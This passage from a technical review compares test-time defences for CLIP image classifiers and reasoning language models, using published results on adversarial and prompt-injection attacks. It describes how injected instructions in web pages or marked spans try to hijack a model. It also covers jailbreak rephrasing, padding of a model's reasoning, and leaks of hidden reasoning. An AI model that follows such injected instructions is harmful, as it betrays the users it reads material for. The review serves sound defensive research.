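*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tests a CLIP defence against both kinds of attacker. The defence makes five flipped or rotated copies of an image and compares their features with those of the original. If the image has been attacked, the differences tend to point in one direction. When the differences agree closely enough, ATAC moves the original's features a long way in the average direction of the differences before classifying the image.

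Against an attacker unaware of the defence, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy over 13 datasets, almost 50 points more than the best earlier defence. But it was 60.2% accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate on attacked images (86.3%) than on clean ones (52.7%).

Su and Balogh offer a convincing explanation for this seemingly impossible result. The attack uses the correct label to push the image's features directly away from the correct class. The direction of that push therefore reveals the correct class, and ATAC follows it in reverse.

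To test the explanation, they raised the attacker's budget to 127.5/255, half the brightness range, and ATAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 98.3%. An attacker with that budget could turn every photograph into the same plain grey square, and no classifier could then be right more than about 10% of the time. The measured score was nearly ten times the highest accuracy possible against such an attacker.

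Other attacks left less of a trace. When the attacker aimed for a chosen wrong label instead of any wrong label, ATAC's average over six datasets dropped from 81.4% to 35.4%. This attacker knew nothing about ATAC and differed only in its goal, which many real attackers would share. The headline figure is therefore far too high even if attackers don't know about the defence.

Su and Balogh then designed two attacks that assume full knowledge of ATAC and ran comparable ones on TTC. The table gives their published averages over six datasets, only two of which were in the previous test. Averages recomputed from the results on each dataset differ from the published ones by up to three points.

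| Defence | Unaware attacker | Attacker tries not to trigger the correction | Attacker exploits the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 24.3% | 7.2% |

Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining robustness "nontrivial", and it is higher than TTC's. The attack on ATAC also takes more than four times as long as the attack on TTC, which they count as an advantage, but about 0.65 seconds per image would not deter anyone.

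The best of the three adversarially fine-tuned models in the comparison averages about 7.6% accuracy under attack on the same six datasets. ATAC seems to lead that model by 69 points when the attacker is unaware of ATAC, but the two are level once the attacker knows about it. ATAC is still more accurate on clean images, averaging about 57% on these datasets compared with about 34% for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model faced only a ten-step attack, so a stronger one might lower its score as well.

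### Giving both sides the same secrecy

A company may have good reason to expect attackers who know little about its system, and testing against such attackers is then informative. But training-time defences can be kept secret too. A company can fine-tune CLIP without publishing the new weights, just as it can add ATAC without announcing it. In both cases, an outsider has only the original CLIP to work with.

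A fair comparison gives the attacker equal knowledge of both defences. An attacker who knows the fine-tuned weights should also know the whole test-time procedure. If the procedure is secret, the fine-tuned weights should be too, and the perturbations for both defences should be computed on the public CLIP model. The published tables test the training-time defence against an attacker with full knowledge of it, but the test-time defence against an attacker with none.

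## Extra reasoning at test time as a defence for language models

A language model can use more computation on an input, without changing its parameters, by writing more intermediate text before it answers. In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that this made a range of attacks fail more often. It also seemed to avoid the loss of accuracy that usually comes with robustness, since longer reasoning tends to make a model more accurate on ordinary questions too. Later experiments showed that the benefit depends on the attacker's goal, what the attacker can see and how developers trained the model.

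### Computation without new data

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each extra token of reasoning gives it another pass through its network before it answers. Longer reasoning is therefore a test-time defence, but unlike adaptation to a batch or a stream, it adds no new data. By the fixed-function argument, a model without tools or memory gets no information about an attack at test time except what the prompt contains.

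Extra reasoning at test time can help a language model make better use of its prompt. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. The user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a line telling the model to reply with a code word instead. The prompt shows that the request came from the user and the line came from the page. A model that answers at once may follow the line because it is the latest instruction, while longer reasoning gives the model room to compare the two sources. Longer reasoning also helps the model apply a rule about which source to obey, but the rule itself has to come from the prompt or from training.

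### Attack success falls as reasoning lengthens

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They varied the computation by requesting more or less reasoning effort, without adapting the request to any attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied, but both models had gone through ordinary safety training, which the tests of harmful requests relied on.

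The simplest tasks were arithmetic and competition mathematics. The prompt told the model to ignore everything inside a marked span, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by 7. These goals are artificial, but they make it clear whether an attack has succeeded.

One attack filled the span with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made it more successful, but for any fixed number of examples its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. A second language model, which revised its attack after each failure for up to 25 attempts, also did worse against longer reasoning. In a browsing task with instructions planted in a web page, the success rate reached zero in most settings. The decline was not always steady. The multiply-by-7 attack failed when the model reasoned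 very little, then became more successful with more reasoning before becoming less successful again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model lacked the computation to carry out the attacker's instruction with so little reasoning.

In another experiment, an attacker had white-box access and could replace words with arbitrary numerical vectors, tuned by gradient descent. Ordinary customers cannot send such vectors. With enough vectors and no limit on their size, the attack succeeded nearly every time, but against an attack of a given strength, more reasoning helped on almost all tasks.

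This last result calls for the same caution as early tests of purification. The attacker tunes the vectors on sampled chains of reasoning, but the model writes a different chain for each new problem. As chains get longer, those used for tuning may resemble the new ones less. The measured improvement could therefore come from a weaker attack rather than a stronger defence. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that more effective attacks may exist.

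That objection applies less to tests with people. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between differed little from each other. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

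### Where more reasoning did not help

More reasoning made little difference when the rule was ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues let an attacking model rephrase harmful requests freely, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually removed the signs of bad intent and asked for information that also has innocent uses. Answering such a question may not break the policy at all, so they attribute these successes more to a mismatch between the policy and the automatic grader than to a failure of robustness. The result was clearer on a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules), where the models' average score on the most damaging tenth of responses improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

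Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. One attack made the model reason less, and worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than at the median length, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. An operator can watch for replies of abnormal length, but these cases also show that a higher level helps on average but not on every input.

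### What changes when the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the reasoning reached its budget, their software ended it and asked for the final answer. If the model tried to stop sooner, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

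The OpenAI result held when only the final answer was judged. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Its resistance to attacks that try to extract a secret from its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts stated what the model should ignore or protect, so it had a clear rule to apply when reasoning. Robustness barely changed on harmful requests, where the boundaries are vaguer.

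The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning itself, as if the attacker could read it. For a 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew. Robustness to secret extraction fell by roughly 60 points, and the reasoning models lost 20 to 40 points of robustness on harmful requests.

Some decline is inevitable under this way of scoring. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it should not, then the probability that a chain of $L$ tokens does so is at least

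$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

When $p$ is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Extra text can add a leak but cannot remove an earlier one, so the size of the drop is more informative than the fact that it occurs.

How much the drop matters depends on the attacker's goal. A model's reasoning might contain a password along with a reminder not to reveal it, and anyone who reads the reasoning then has the password, whatever the final answer says. They can also use any harmful instructions in the reasoning. But someone who injects an instruction usually wants to change what the model finally does, and gains little if the model considers the instruction but rejects it. Wu and colleagues also make this point, and it makes their largest reversal the least worrying in practice.

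Hiding the reasoning removes most of the problem, but not all. Some models call outside tools while they reason, so a bad decision can take effect before the final answer. In a simulation of this, one model's robustness dropped from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew to 8,000 tokens. The open models did not use real tools, and Wu and colleagues treat the result as a proof of concept. Hidden reasoning can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants exposed the reasoning of both o1 models at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

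The same defence can look better or worse with more computation, depending on whether the threat model includes an attacker who can read the model's intermediate text. This distinction does not apply to a static image classifier, which produces no such text.

### Reasoning about an image the model has already misread

Images were the other weak spot in OpenAI's experiments. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of attacked photographs with little reasoning and 39% with the most. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a simple test. Three vision-language models, which take images and text together, described an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to name the subject from each description alone.

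LLaVA, an ordinary model, described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. A model with light adversarial training described a black duck, which also led to a wrong answer. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and from that description Claude named the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more. Extra reasoning can only use the information about the image that the description preserves.

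McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation at test time helps more when the components of attacked inputs resemble the training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Adversarial training brings attacked images closer to what the model has seen, so it should make later reasoning more effective. The hypothesis might also explain why o1 did well on text without special training, since injected sentences mostly consist of familiar words.

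Their first test used white-box attacks. The attacker tried to make a model misreport an object's colour, shape or texture, while the prompt contained a correct description of the object and an instruction to trust it over the image. Repeating the description several times was a crude way to add computation. The table gives the average number of gradient steps the attack needed, out of a maximum of 100.

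| Model | Adversarial training | Attack budget | No description | Once | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light, at 2/255 | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA | None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light, at 2/255 | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive, at 8/255 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Delta2-LLaVA withstood all 100 attack steps at the smaller budget. At the larger budget, a successful attack on it took an average of 63 steps instead of 25, while the other two models gained one to three steps. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but two thirds of Delta2-LLaVA's gain came from including the description once, which adds information as well as computation. The four further repetitions added 12 steps, with standard errors of eight to ten on each average. An attack of 63 steps also still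 takes little compute.

The second test is closer to real reasoning. Five models classified 200 photographs, clean and attacked, with and without writing out their reasoning first. The attacker had computed the perturbations on other models. The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so only the gains from reasoning are comparable between the two groups.

| Model | Adversarial training | Attacked images, without → with reasoning | Gain on attacked images | Gain on clean images |
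|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 38.0% → 44.5% | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0% → 27.5% | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0% → 18.0% | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 56.0% → 65.5% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 62.0% → 73.0% | 11.0 | 10.5 |

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the last two gains on attacked images are statistically significant at the 1% level. This is a weak argument, because LLaVA's gain and FARE-LLaVA's differ by only six photographs. The comparison with clean images is more persuasive. All three ordinary models lost about half or more of the benefit of reasoning under attack, while both robust models kept all of it.

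The third test used InternVL 3.5, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens substantially improved its accuracy on attacked images only after McDonald and colleagues had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

### Partners and partial substitutes

Adversarial training and longer reasoning worked best together in these results, so it is misleading to treat them as rivals. Compared with plain LLaVA on attacked images, reasoning alone added 6.5 points, extensive adversarial training alone added 24, and the two together added 35, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. The value of the test-time defence therefore depends on the base model, since reasoning added about 11 points to the adversarially trained model and 6.5 to plain LLaVA.

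Robust training and test-time reasoning don't always reinforce each other. McDonald and colleagues trained several versions of InternVL's image encoder. Versions trained at 4/255 were more accurate on attacked images with almost no reasoning, though somewhat less accurate on clean ones, and gained little from reasoning longer. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already captured most of the available gain. Their own experiments therefore contradict the general claim that more robust models gain more from reasoning. The results fit better with the narrower claim that reasoning helps when the model can read the attacked input but has not yet learned to answer it correctly at once.

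The hypothesis is also imprecise, since it gives no way to measure how closely the components of an input resemble the training data. For images, the attack budgets used in training and testing are a reasonable proxy, but text has no obvious equivalent, so the hypothesis is hard to refute for language models.

### Results on newer models

The o1 models are now old, and tests on later ones have given mixed results. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) pressed nine reasoning models to change their answers over several turns of conversation. Most resisted significantly better than ordinary instruction-following models, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Because this comparison is between different models, it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) changes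 only the effort setting, in a test that splits a harmful request into pieces that look innocent separately. With no additional text around the pieces, safe responses rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium, but only to 92% at high.

Other results suggest that extra reasoning can make attacks more successful. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that switching reasoning on made injections succeed more often on Qwen-Flash in nearly every setting. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which attackers padded the model's reasoning with harmless content, and their success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% or more with extended reasoning. In that study the attacker chose what the model reasoned about, whereas in the OpenAI experiments the defender asked for the extra reasoning.

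The strongest challenge to this defence comes from research on refusals. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look suspicious. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first reasoning token, predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Once a fifth of the reasoning was complete, different continuations rarely changed the decision. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point also had little effect.

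Turning on reasoning left the models' usual decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where decisions changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models tended to comply more with both kinds, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. If only harmful requests had been measured, reasoning would have looked like a defence for GPT-OSS-20B and a weakness for the other three.

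Ri and colleagues found that a test-time defence and a training-time defence both made Qwen3-8B comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. Starting the model's reasoning with a short safety reminder cut its compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 68.2% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 13.5%. ThinkSafe, a training-time method, cut compliance to 30.9% and raised wrongful refusals to 44.6%. Ranking the two by attack success alone would put ThinkSafe first despite its higher rate of wrongful refusals.

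Reasoning may have more influence on how a model responds to injections. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how much of an agent's decision to obey an injected instruction is already settled when it reads the instruction. Switching reasoning on lowered that share by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.46. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that reasoning helps most when a clear rule conflicts with an instruction in the input, and least when the model has already learned a general inclination to refuse or comply. But a model can still make the wrong decision while reasoning, as the Qwen-Flash results show.

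Figures from deployed systems do little to settle whether extra reasoning helps. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), reports that prompt injections against its browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with reasoning on and no other safeguards. With safeguards, the rate fell to 0.5% with reasoning on and was zero with reasoning off. This difference shows no benefit from reasoning, but it is too small to show harm.

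### When both sides can buy more computation

Zaremba and colleagues plotted attack success against the resources of both sides, which is better than reporting a single score. Their main finding, that success tends to zero for a fixed attack as reasoning grows, still leaves open who wins when both sides spend more. Suppose an attacker with budget $a$ succeeds against a defender with budget $d$ with probability

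$$\frac{a}{a+d}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{a^2}{a^2+d}.$$

Both formulas fall to zero as $d$ grows. When the attacker doubles their budget, the defender must double theirs to hold the success rate steady under the first formula, and quadruple it under the second. The experiments cannot distinguish such cases well, because they measure the attacker's resources in examples, attempts or gradient steps and the defender's in computation.

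*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures attacks in a common unit, the number of arithmetic operations. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens, and computing a gradient adds about twice that many. The paper totals the operations each attack uses and reports the average per prompt by the time half the attacks have succeeded. The idea comes from cryptography, where the strength of a system is measured by the work needed to break it.

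By this formula, 5,000 tokens of reasoning from a model with 8 billion parameters cost

$$2\times(8\times10^9)\times5000=8\times10^{13}$$

operations, or 80 trillion. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt also needed about 80 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate on one model of that size, which was not reasoning at length. Adding 5,000 tokens to every reply would therefore cost the defender as much per honest request as that attacker spent on a prompt. Adversarial training has the opposite cost structure, with a large bill before deployment and none per request.

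The attacker's cost depends on who runs the model. An attacker who pays for each query also pays for the longer reasoning, so the defence makes each attempt more expensive even if it doesn't make it less likely to succeed. If the attacker instead plants an instruction on a web page, the victim pays for all the reasoning, and one page can reach many agents. Counting the operations an attack uses can also exaggerate robustness, because some of the increase may come from running the model rather than from the attack being harder. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a gradient attack took 20 times as many operations on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one with half a billion, but the larger model uses 14 times as many at every step.

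Attackers can also save effort by reusing attacks or retrying them. Ehghaghi and colleagues computed attacks on one open model and transferred them to another, where 15% succeeded. Retrying can work better. VentureBeat reports that one type of injection against Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning on, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, ten would be enough to reach 86%, so the attack must succeed quickly in some cases and almost never in others.

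A fair test of longer reasoning would fix the defender's computation per request, increase the attacker's resources, and report both the number of attempts and the total computation. It would give the same computation per request to alternatives, such as a larger model that answers immediately. It would also let the attacker redesign the attack at each reasoning level, since an attack tuned against short reasoning may fail against long reasoning only because nobody retuned it.

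## Whether a test-time defence adds to a well-trained model

A developer who wants a more robust classifier can often download one, so most users need to know how much a test-time defence adds to the best static model they can run. A gain over a weaker model may not show this. Among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues attacked, those added to weak models kept some gain, while the five built on adversarially trained networks added nothing. Tent's best-known gains against corruptions were also over ordinary networks.

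### Marginal gain

Write $A(f)$ for the accuracy of a static model $f$ on shifted or attacked data, and $A(f,D)$ for its accuracy with the defence $D$ added. Papers usually report $A(f,D)-A(f)$ for some convenient $f$. The marginal gain is the same difference for $f^*$, the most accurate static model within the user's computing budget:

$$A(f^*,D)-A(f^*).$$

Which of two methods works better can depend on the base model. Suppose a weak model misclassifies 40 of 100 photographs, 30 because a new camera darkens them and 10 because the object is small. A stronger model misclassifies 20, 4 because they are dark and 16 because the object is small. Method A corrects half of the errors on dark photographs, and method B corrects half of the errors on small objects. The weak model's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% with A and to 65% with B, while the strong model's rises from 80% to 82% with A and to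 88% with B. Someone with the strong model would therefore choose the wrong method if they relied on a paper that tested only the weak one.

The best static model is not always the best base, though. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, adapted two small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their normalisation layers. The one with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, had the lower error on corrupted images before adaptation (18.6% against 25.8%). Entropy minimisation then cut its error only to 18.0%, but cut the batch-normalised network's to 13.1%. A user who is free to choose the base should therefore look at

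$$\max_f A(f,D)-\max_f A(f),$$

which is never smaller than the marginal gain, since $f^*$ is one of the candidates. For these two networks, the gain over the weaker base is 12.7 points, the marginal gain 0.6, and the gain with a free choice of base 5.5.

### Fifteen methods on several base models

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, varied the base model directly. Their benchmark, TTA-VLM, runs 15 adaptation methods for vision-language models on 15 datasets. Ten of the datasets cover fine-grained tasks, such as recognising aircraft models, textures or types of land in satellite images, and the other five are ImageNet and its variants. Eight methods are episodic and work from a single image and 63 altered copies of it. The other seven are online and carry information forward from earlier images. All methods use the same starting weights and wording for the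 class descriptions, and the online methods receive the images in the same order. Each method uses its developers' recommended settings.

The table shows how four of the methods change average accuracy on the fine-grained tasks. TPT, the 2022 method that began this line of work, adjusts the text prompt until the model's most confident predictions for copies of an image agree. ZERO changes no parameters and takes a vote among the most confident predictions. TDA compares each image with stored features of earlier ones, and ECALP spreads labels between similar images. CoOp and MaPLe are versions of CLIP with prompts tuned on 16 labelled photographs per ImageNet class, and TeCoA is an adversarially fine-tuned version. SigLIP is a separate model with a different training loss.

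| Base model | Accuracy without adaptation | TPT (one image) | ZERO (one image) | TDA (online) | ECALP (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 55.8% | +2.0 | −0.1 | +2.3 | +3.5 |
| CoOp, ResNet-50 | 56.2% | +0.9 | −0.2 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| TeCoA, ResNet-50 | 36.2% | −0.3 | −1.7 | +3.7 | +5.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 63.7% | +1.1 | +0.2 | +2.6 | +4.2 |
| MaPLe, ViT-B/16 | 64.6% | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.2 | +3.2 |
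| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 73.9% | +0.2 | −2.5 | not tested | not tested |

Changing the model helps more than any of these methods. SigLIP without adaptation is ten points more accurate than CLIP with an image network of the same size, while the best adaptation method adds about four points to CLIP. TPT also takes about six times as long per image as plain CLIP, and a developer could use that time to run a larger model instead. ECALP takes only about 10% longer, so its gain is much easier to justify.

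On the fine-grained datasets, TPT was the only one of the eight episodic methods to beat unadapted SigLIP's average accuracy of 73.89%. But this average depends heavily on the satellite images. Three of the other methods averaged slightly higher than unadapted SigLIP on the other nine datasets, but fell below it overall because they lost four to eight points on satellite images. ZERO lost 17 points on satellite images and 7 on aircraft, which accounts for nearly all of its deficit, but it raised SigLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 45.05% to 61.81%. Whether a single-image method is worth adding to SigLIP therefore depends on which images the user has.

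Gains were mostly smaller on CoOp and MaPLe than on plain CLIP. ECALP was slightly more accurate on plain CLIP (67.95%) than on MaPLe (67.79%), so tuning the prompts in advance brought no benefit once ECALP was running. Sheng and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation combines poorly with training-time tuning. That conclusion is too broad for the online methods, since two of them, TDA and BoostAdapter, kept almost all of their gain on CoOp.

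The ranking also reversed, as in the example with methods A and B. TPT beat RLCF, another single-image method, by 0.7 points on plain CLIP but lost to it by 1.2 points on CoOp. RLCF uses the original CLIP to score the adapted model's answers, so on CoOp it adds a second model with somewhat different strengths. Part of its gain may come from combining the two.

The two groups of methods differ most clearly on the adversarially tuned TeCoA. Five of the six single-image methods tested on it lowered its accuracy, and the sixth added 0.3 points. Most online methods raised its accuracy, but DPE lowered it to 18.2%. The results for OnZeta, another online method, match those of a different method on every dataset, so its row is probably a copying error. The difference between the groups fits the fixed-function argument, since only the online methods receive extra information about the new conditions.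 However, all these accuracies are for clean images and do not show whether an adapted TeCoA keeps its resistance to attack.

### What the accuracy gains cost

The adapted models' confidence was also a worse guide to their accuracy. On the fine-grained tasks, expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 5.7% for plain CLIP with a ResNet-50, 11.3% after TPT and 32.2% after ECALP, the most accurate method. On aircraft, ECALP was right 17% of the time with a calibration error of 73%, which implies an average confidence of about 90%. A system that refers low-confidence images to a person would refer very few of those mistakes. C-TPT, a variant of TPT designed to protect calibration, raised the calibration error only to 6.6% and kept most of TPT's gain in accuracy.

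The problem also occurs outside vision-language models. Rusak and colleagues had already found that self-learning raised an ordinary ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet-C from 2.3% to 10.6%, and to 18.7% at the highest corruption severity.

TTA-VLM's scores under attack overstate the methods' robustness. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, ZERO and a related method, R-TPT, both classified about 38% of attacked images correctly, compared with 2% for plain CLIP and for TPT. Sheng and colleagues computed the perturbations on undefended CLIP, because many of the methods contain steps that have no gradient. The scores therefore apply only to an attacker who does not know about the defence, as did those of the CLIP defences that failed against informed attackers. The aircraft figures are probably another copying error, because they nearly match the clean accuracies of a different CLIP model.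 Without them, plain CLIP scores almost zero and the two best methods score about 40%.

Attacked images can also harm an online method's predictions for clean ones. When Sheng and colleagues mixed attacked images into the stream, average accuracy on the clean images fell by 0.1 to 1.9 points. On satellite images, TDA lost its entire ten-point gain.

Xing and colleagues tested their counterattack defence, TTC, on plain CLIP and on three adversarially fine-tuned versions. The attacker had a budget of 1/255 and knew the model's weights but not the defence.

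| Base model | Robust accuracy alone | With TTC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 2.7% | 39.2% | 36.5 |
| FARE | 20.0% | 33.9% | 13.9 |
| TeCoA | 26.5% | 29.1% | 2.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 28.8% | 30.8% | 2.1 |

TTC adds less when the base model is more robust, and its marginal gain over the best static model is 2 points instead of 36. Xing and colleagues explain that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image network less sensitive to small pixel changes, and TTC relies on that sensitivity. Plain CLIP with TTC has the highest score in the table, but choosing it would be a mistake if the attacker might learn about TTC, because attacks later designed for TTC removed almost all of its protection. A marginal gain against attacks is therefore meaningful only if the tester searches for new perturbations against both systems.

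### Robust models that did improve

The older results on corruptions are more favourable. Rusak and colleagues used self-learning, in which a model trains on its own predictions. One version minimises entropy, as Tent does. Another treats the model's predicted labels as correct but uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong ones. They applied the second version to some of the most robust ImageNet models of 2021 and measured mean corruption error on ImageNet-C.

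| Model | Training | Without adaptation | With self-learning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.7 | 50.5 | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix and DeepAugment | 53.6 | 41.7 | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Ordinary | 66.6 | 43.2 | 35% |
| ResNeXt-101 | AugMix and DeepAugment | 44.5 | 34.8 | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7 | 40.9 | 21% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million extra images | 28.3 | 22.0 | 22% |

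Adaptation improved every model, and combining it with robust training worked better than either alone. Better base models gained fewer points, but self-learning still removed just over a fifth of the error from each of the four better-trained models, compared with about a third from the ordinary ones. Robust training seems to have already fixed some of the errors that adaptation corrects most easily, which is probably also one reason Zhao and colleagues saw adaptation add little after training with AugMix.

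The conditions in these experiments favoured adaptation, because most of the models made several passes over the test images and each batch contained a single corruption. However, Rusak and colleagues chose the settings on four corruptions that were not part of the test, so they did not tune on test labels. They advise researchers to test new methods on the most robust model available, because that is where practitioners need an improvement.

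The gains were less dependable on other shifts. Self-learning reduced EfficientNet-L2's error from 23.5% to 17.4% on the drawings and renditions of ImageNet-R, and from 16.5% to 14.8% on ImageNet-A, but raised it from 77.9% to 94.3% on infographics. Rusak and colleagues attribute this failure to poor initial predictions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an ordinary ResNet-50 started with a higher error on the same images, and self-learning reduced it from 89.6% to 85.1%.

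### Adapting self-supervised models

Many newer image models learn general features from unlabelled images, which is called self-supervised learning. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, Han, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing adaptation methods work on three such models, DINO, MoCo and iBOT. These models have no classifier, so the researchers averaged the features of the labelled ImageNet photographs in each class and assigned each test image to the class with the most similar average. They used the same architecture for every network and tested each on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in sequence, at the highest severity.

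| Base model | Accuracy on clean images | Error on ImageNet-C | Gain from the best of five existing methods | Gain from AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 83.6% | 55.8% | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| DINO | 63.1% | 69.2% | 2.6 | 16.2 |
| MoCo | 60.0% | 76.5% | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| iBOT | 65.9% | 68.0% | 0.9 | 19.9 |

The existing methods, including Tent, CoTTA and SAR, added little to the self-supervised models, even though those models had more errors to correct. Han and colleagues found that DINO's confident predictions were less likely to be right than equally confident ones from the network trained with labels, so minimising entropy often reinforced mistakes.

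Han and colleagues' own method, AWS, relies less on confidence. It pulls together the features of images that share a top prediction, pushes apart those whose leading predictions have no class in common, and keeps the features close to their original values. With AWS, DINO's error fell to 53.0%, below the 55.8% of the unadapted network trained with labels. Han and colleagues present this as a sign of self-supervised models' potential, but only DINO was adapted in this comparison. When the network trained with labels also used AWS, its error was 39.4%.

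Rusak and colleagues had obtained a similar result by continuing to train a small DINO model on the test images with its original loss. Updating all the weights cut its mean corruption error from 62.3 to 43.5. More recent work also suggests that strong pretrained features can be improved without labels. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), self-supervised adaptation of SigLIP2, SigLIP's successor, raised a combined score for precision and recall on images from unfamiliar wildlife cameras from 11.3 to 16.9. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) keeps CLIP as the main model and adds a frozen self-supervised model, whose features help CLIP adapt to each batch. The right static baseline for that method combines both models with their weights frozen, since the second model could improve accuracy without any adaptation.

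### Why gains shrink or disappear

If a good model simply has fewer errors left to correct, gains should follow the base model's error rate, as those of Rusak and colleagues roughly do. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, give a related explanation based on model size. They retrained a classifier's last layer for each test image, using the 50 most similar labelled training images, which raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 71.3% to 72.6%. Across image and language tasks, the benefit shrank as models grew. They argue that a small model cannot represent everything it has learned equally well, so it gains from concentrating on what the current image requires. Their results suggest that a larger static model can replace some test-time training, although the experiments involved no distribution shift.

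Having fewer errors left to fix cannot explain the other failures. CoOp's error rate is within half a point of plain CLIP's, yet TPT improves CoOp less than half as much as it improves CLIP. TeCoA has far more errors than CLIP, but most single-image methods made it worse. The self-supervised models also had many errors left. In one experiment, extra reasoning even improved adversarially trained vision-language models more than ordinary ones.

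A mismatch between the model's features and the adaptation loss fits the self-supervised results better. With the same starting features, changing the method raised the gain from between 0.9 and 2.6 points to between 7 and 20. Han and colleagues also tried four learning rates on these models, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the older methods' weak results. Similarly, new normalisation statistics did not help the network pretrained on Instagram images, but self-learning removed a fifth of its error. Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of the loss, because the methods also differed in which parameters they changed.

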